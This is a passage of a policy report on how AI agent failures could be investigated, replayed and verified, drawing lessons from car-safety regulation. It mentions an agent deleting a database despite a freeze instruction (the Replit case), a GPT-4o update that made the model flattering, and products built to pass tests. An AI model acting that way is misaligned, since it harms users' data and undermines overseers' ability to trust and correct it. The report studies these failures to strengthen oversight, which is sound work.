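Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations do more of this work in advance. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. Before a company can sell one, a national authority reviews its safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. If the authority approves the system, other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. By early 2026, Americans had been using versions of Full Self-Driving on public roads for years. The Dutch authority was then still reviewing it, according to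 CBT News, in a process that could influence approval across Europe.

Requiring approval before a product is sold puts the burden of delay on the company. Tesla could keep selling Autopilot during the 28 months NHTSA spent building its case, whereas a carmaker that needs approval has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. An examiner could also have noticed before any crash that a hand resting on the wheel satisfied Autopilot's check on the driver. But a test before sale would probably not reveal how someone behaves after 11,000 miles with BlueCruise. Companies can also design products to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with diesels that European authorities approved. Their software recognized emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them.

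Software updates create another difficulty, since the approved version may soon be out of date. A separate UN regulation requires carmakers to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, to go back to the authority. If a developer changes an agent's model, instructions or tools every few weeks, a similar rule could mean almost continuous review.

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside examiner, much as carmakers do in the United States. The certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed for agents, based on private tests by an independent body, would be closer to the UN approach.

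### Who could investigate an agent

Suppose a widely used coding agent has deleted several companies' databases. No single body could do everything NHTSA did in the Autopilot case.

| Step | Who could do it for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Demand logs and internal documents | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), if the case involves consumer protection; the EU's AI Office, for the underlying model; the parties to a lawsuit |
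| Test the product | Anyone with an account, but usually only the current version |
| Compare it with rivals | Independent researchers, or the FTC by questioning several companies |
| Order a remedy | The FTC, through a settlement or litigation; the European Commission, for the model |
| Check the remedy | No body has this specific job |

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has the strongest powers. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to the model, and the fault may be in another company's scaffolding or permission settings. National authorities supervise most such products, and their main powers apply to high-risk systems,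 which generally don't include coding agents.

The FTC can question a whole industry without first alleging that anyone broke the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. It could send similar orders about agents that delete data, much as NHTSA wrote to Tesla's competitors. But the FTC is a consumer-protection and competition agency, and it would have to build up the technical staff that NHTSA already has for cars.

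California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law creates no team to investigate causes. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has people who can test models, but it has worked through voluntary agreements with developers.

### A safety board for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures of algorithms. A board like this could look at the developer, the customer and the regulator together, and it would have no rules of its own to defend.

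The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created under a 2021 executive order, brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents. In its 2024 report on a breach of Microsoft's email service, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors and found that Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had obtained a crucial key. The board published this blunt criticism even though it had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation. In January 2025, however, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks.

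An AI board would therefore need to be established by law, with the power to obtain logs and members an administration can't easily remove. It would also have to choose its cases carefully. The NTSB has published only six investigations of Level 2 crashes in a decade, and a board working at that pace would be useful for investigating unusual failures with wide implications, not routine deletions.

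For now, the most detailed accounts come from developers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that its tests and a trial with users had looked good, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's standard evaluations had missed the problem, and its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find it.

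Both accounts are candid and useful to other developers. But neither company had to publish one, and each chose which facts to include. If Ford had written the only account of the BlueCruise crashes, it might have reported only that there were "no equipment failures".

### Replaying a failure

If the developer has kept the full record, investigators can rerun an agent incident, which they can't do with a car crash like the one in San Antonio. They can give the same model the same instructions and files a thousand times. They can also change one thing at a time. In the Replit case, for example, they could repeat the freeze instruction just before the deletion and see whether the agent still went ahead.

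The replay has to include the agent's tools. An agent that queried a database in July will get different answers in October, so the investigator needs either a copy of the database as it was in July or a simulation that returns the recorded answers. The simulation fails once the agent gives a command it didn't give in the original run, because the record contains no answer to it.

One replay proves little, since models can respond differently to identical input. If an agent deletes the database in 1 of every 500 replays, an investigator who runs 100 has about an 82% chance of never seeing the deletion. A developer could therefore honestly report that it could not reproduce the failure.

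A replay also requires that the model still exist. Developers often replace models within months, and many models stay in general use for less than 28 months. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That helps, but a replay also needs the scaffolding and instructions from the day of the incident. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sensibly requires a provider to inform the authorities after a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A developer could comply by saving a complete copy and then repairing the live version at once.

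A remedy can reach users of a hosted agent within hours, far faster than Tesla's recall. But it may not reach customers who run their own copy of an open model or have written their own scaffolding, because the developer can't update either one. Even a good update can cause problems for customers whose software depended on the old behavior.

### Verifying that an update fixed the fault

Remedies are easiest to verify when they don't depend on the model's judgment. If a developer says its agent can no longer reach live databases, a tester can try to connect using the agent's credentials. The connection should fail every time, and the tester can repeat the check after each update.

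Verifying a change to the model's behavior takes many more tests. Suppose the old version deleted the database in 20 of 1,000 replays and the new version deleted it in none. The improvement is real, but the new version's failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replays without a failure. At 10 cents each, they would cost $3,000, far less than driving millions of miles.

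Those replays would all start from one incident, so a developer could fix that case without fixing similar ones. An outside tester should therefore write variations that the developer hasn't seen, with different databases, different wording of the freeze, and longer sessions. The tester should also check that the agent still deletes records when a user properly asks it to, because an agent that refuses every deletion would pass the other tests.

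The developer should next gather evidence from actual use. It could give the update to a randomly chosen half of its customers for two weeks and change nothing else. If the old version causes a wrongful deletion once in 50,000 tasks and each group runs 5 million tasks, the developer should see about 100 deletions in the group without the update. About 50 in the other group would be strong evidence that the update had halved the rate. This method suits faults that are serious but reversible. If people could die, the developer should send the update to everyone at once and accept weaker evidence about how well it works.
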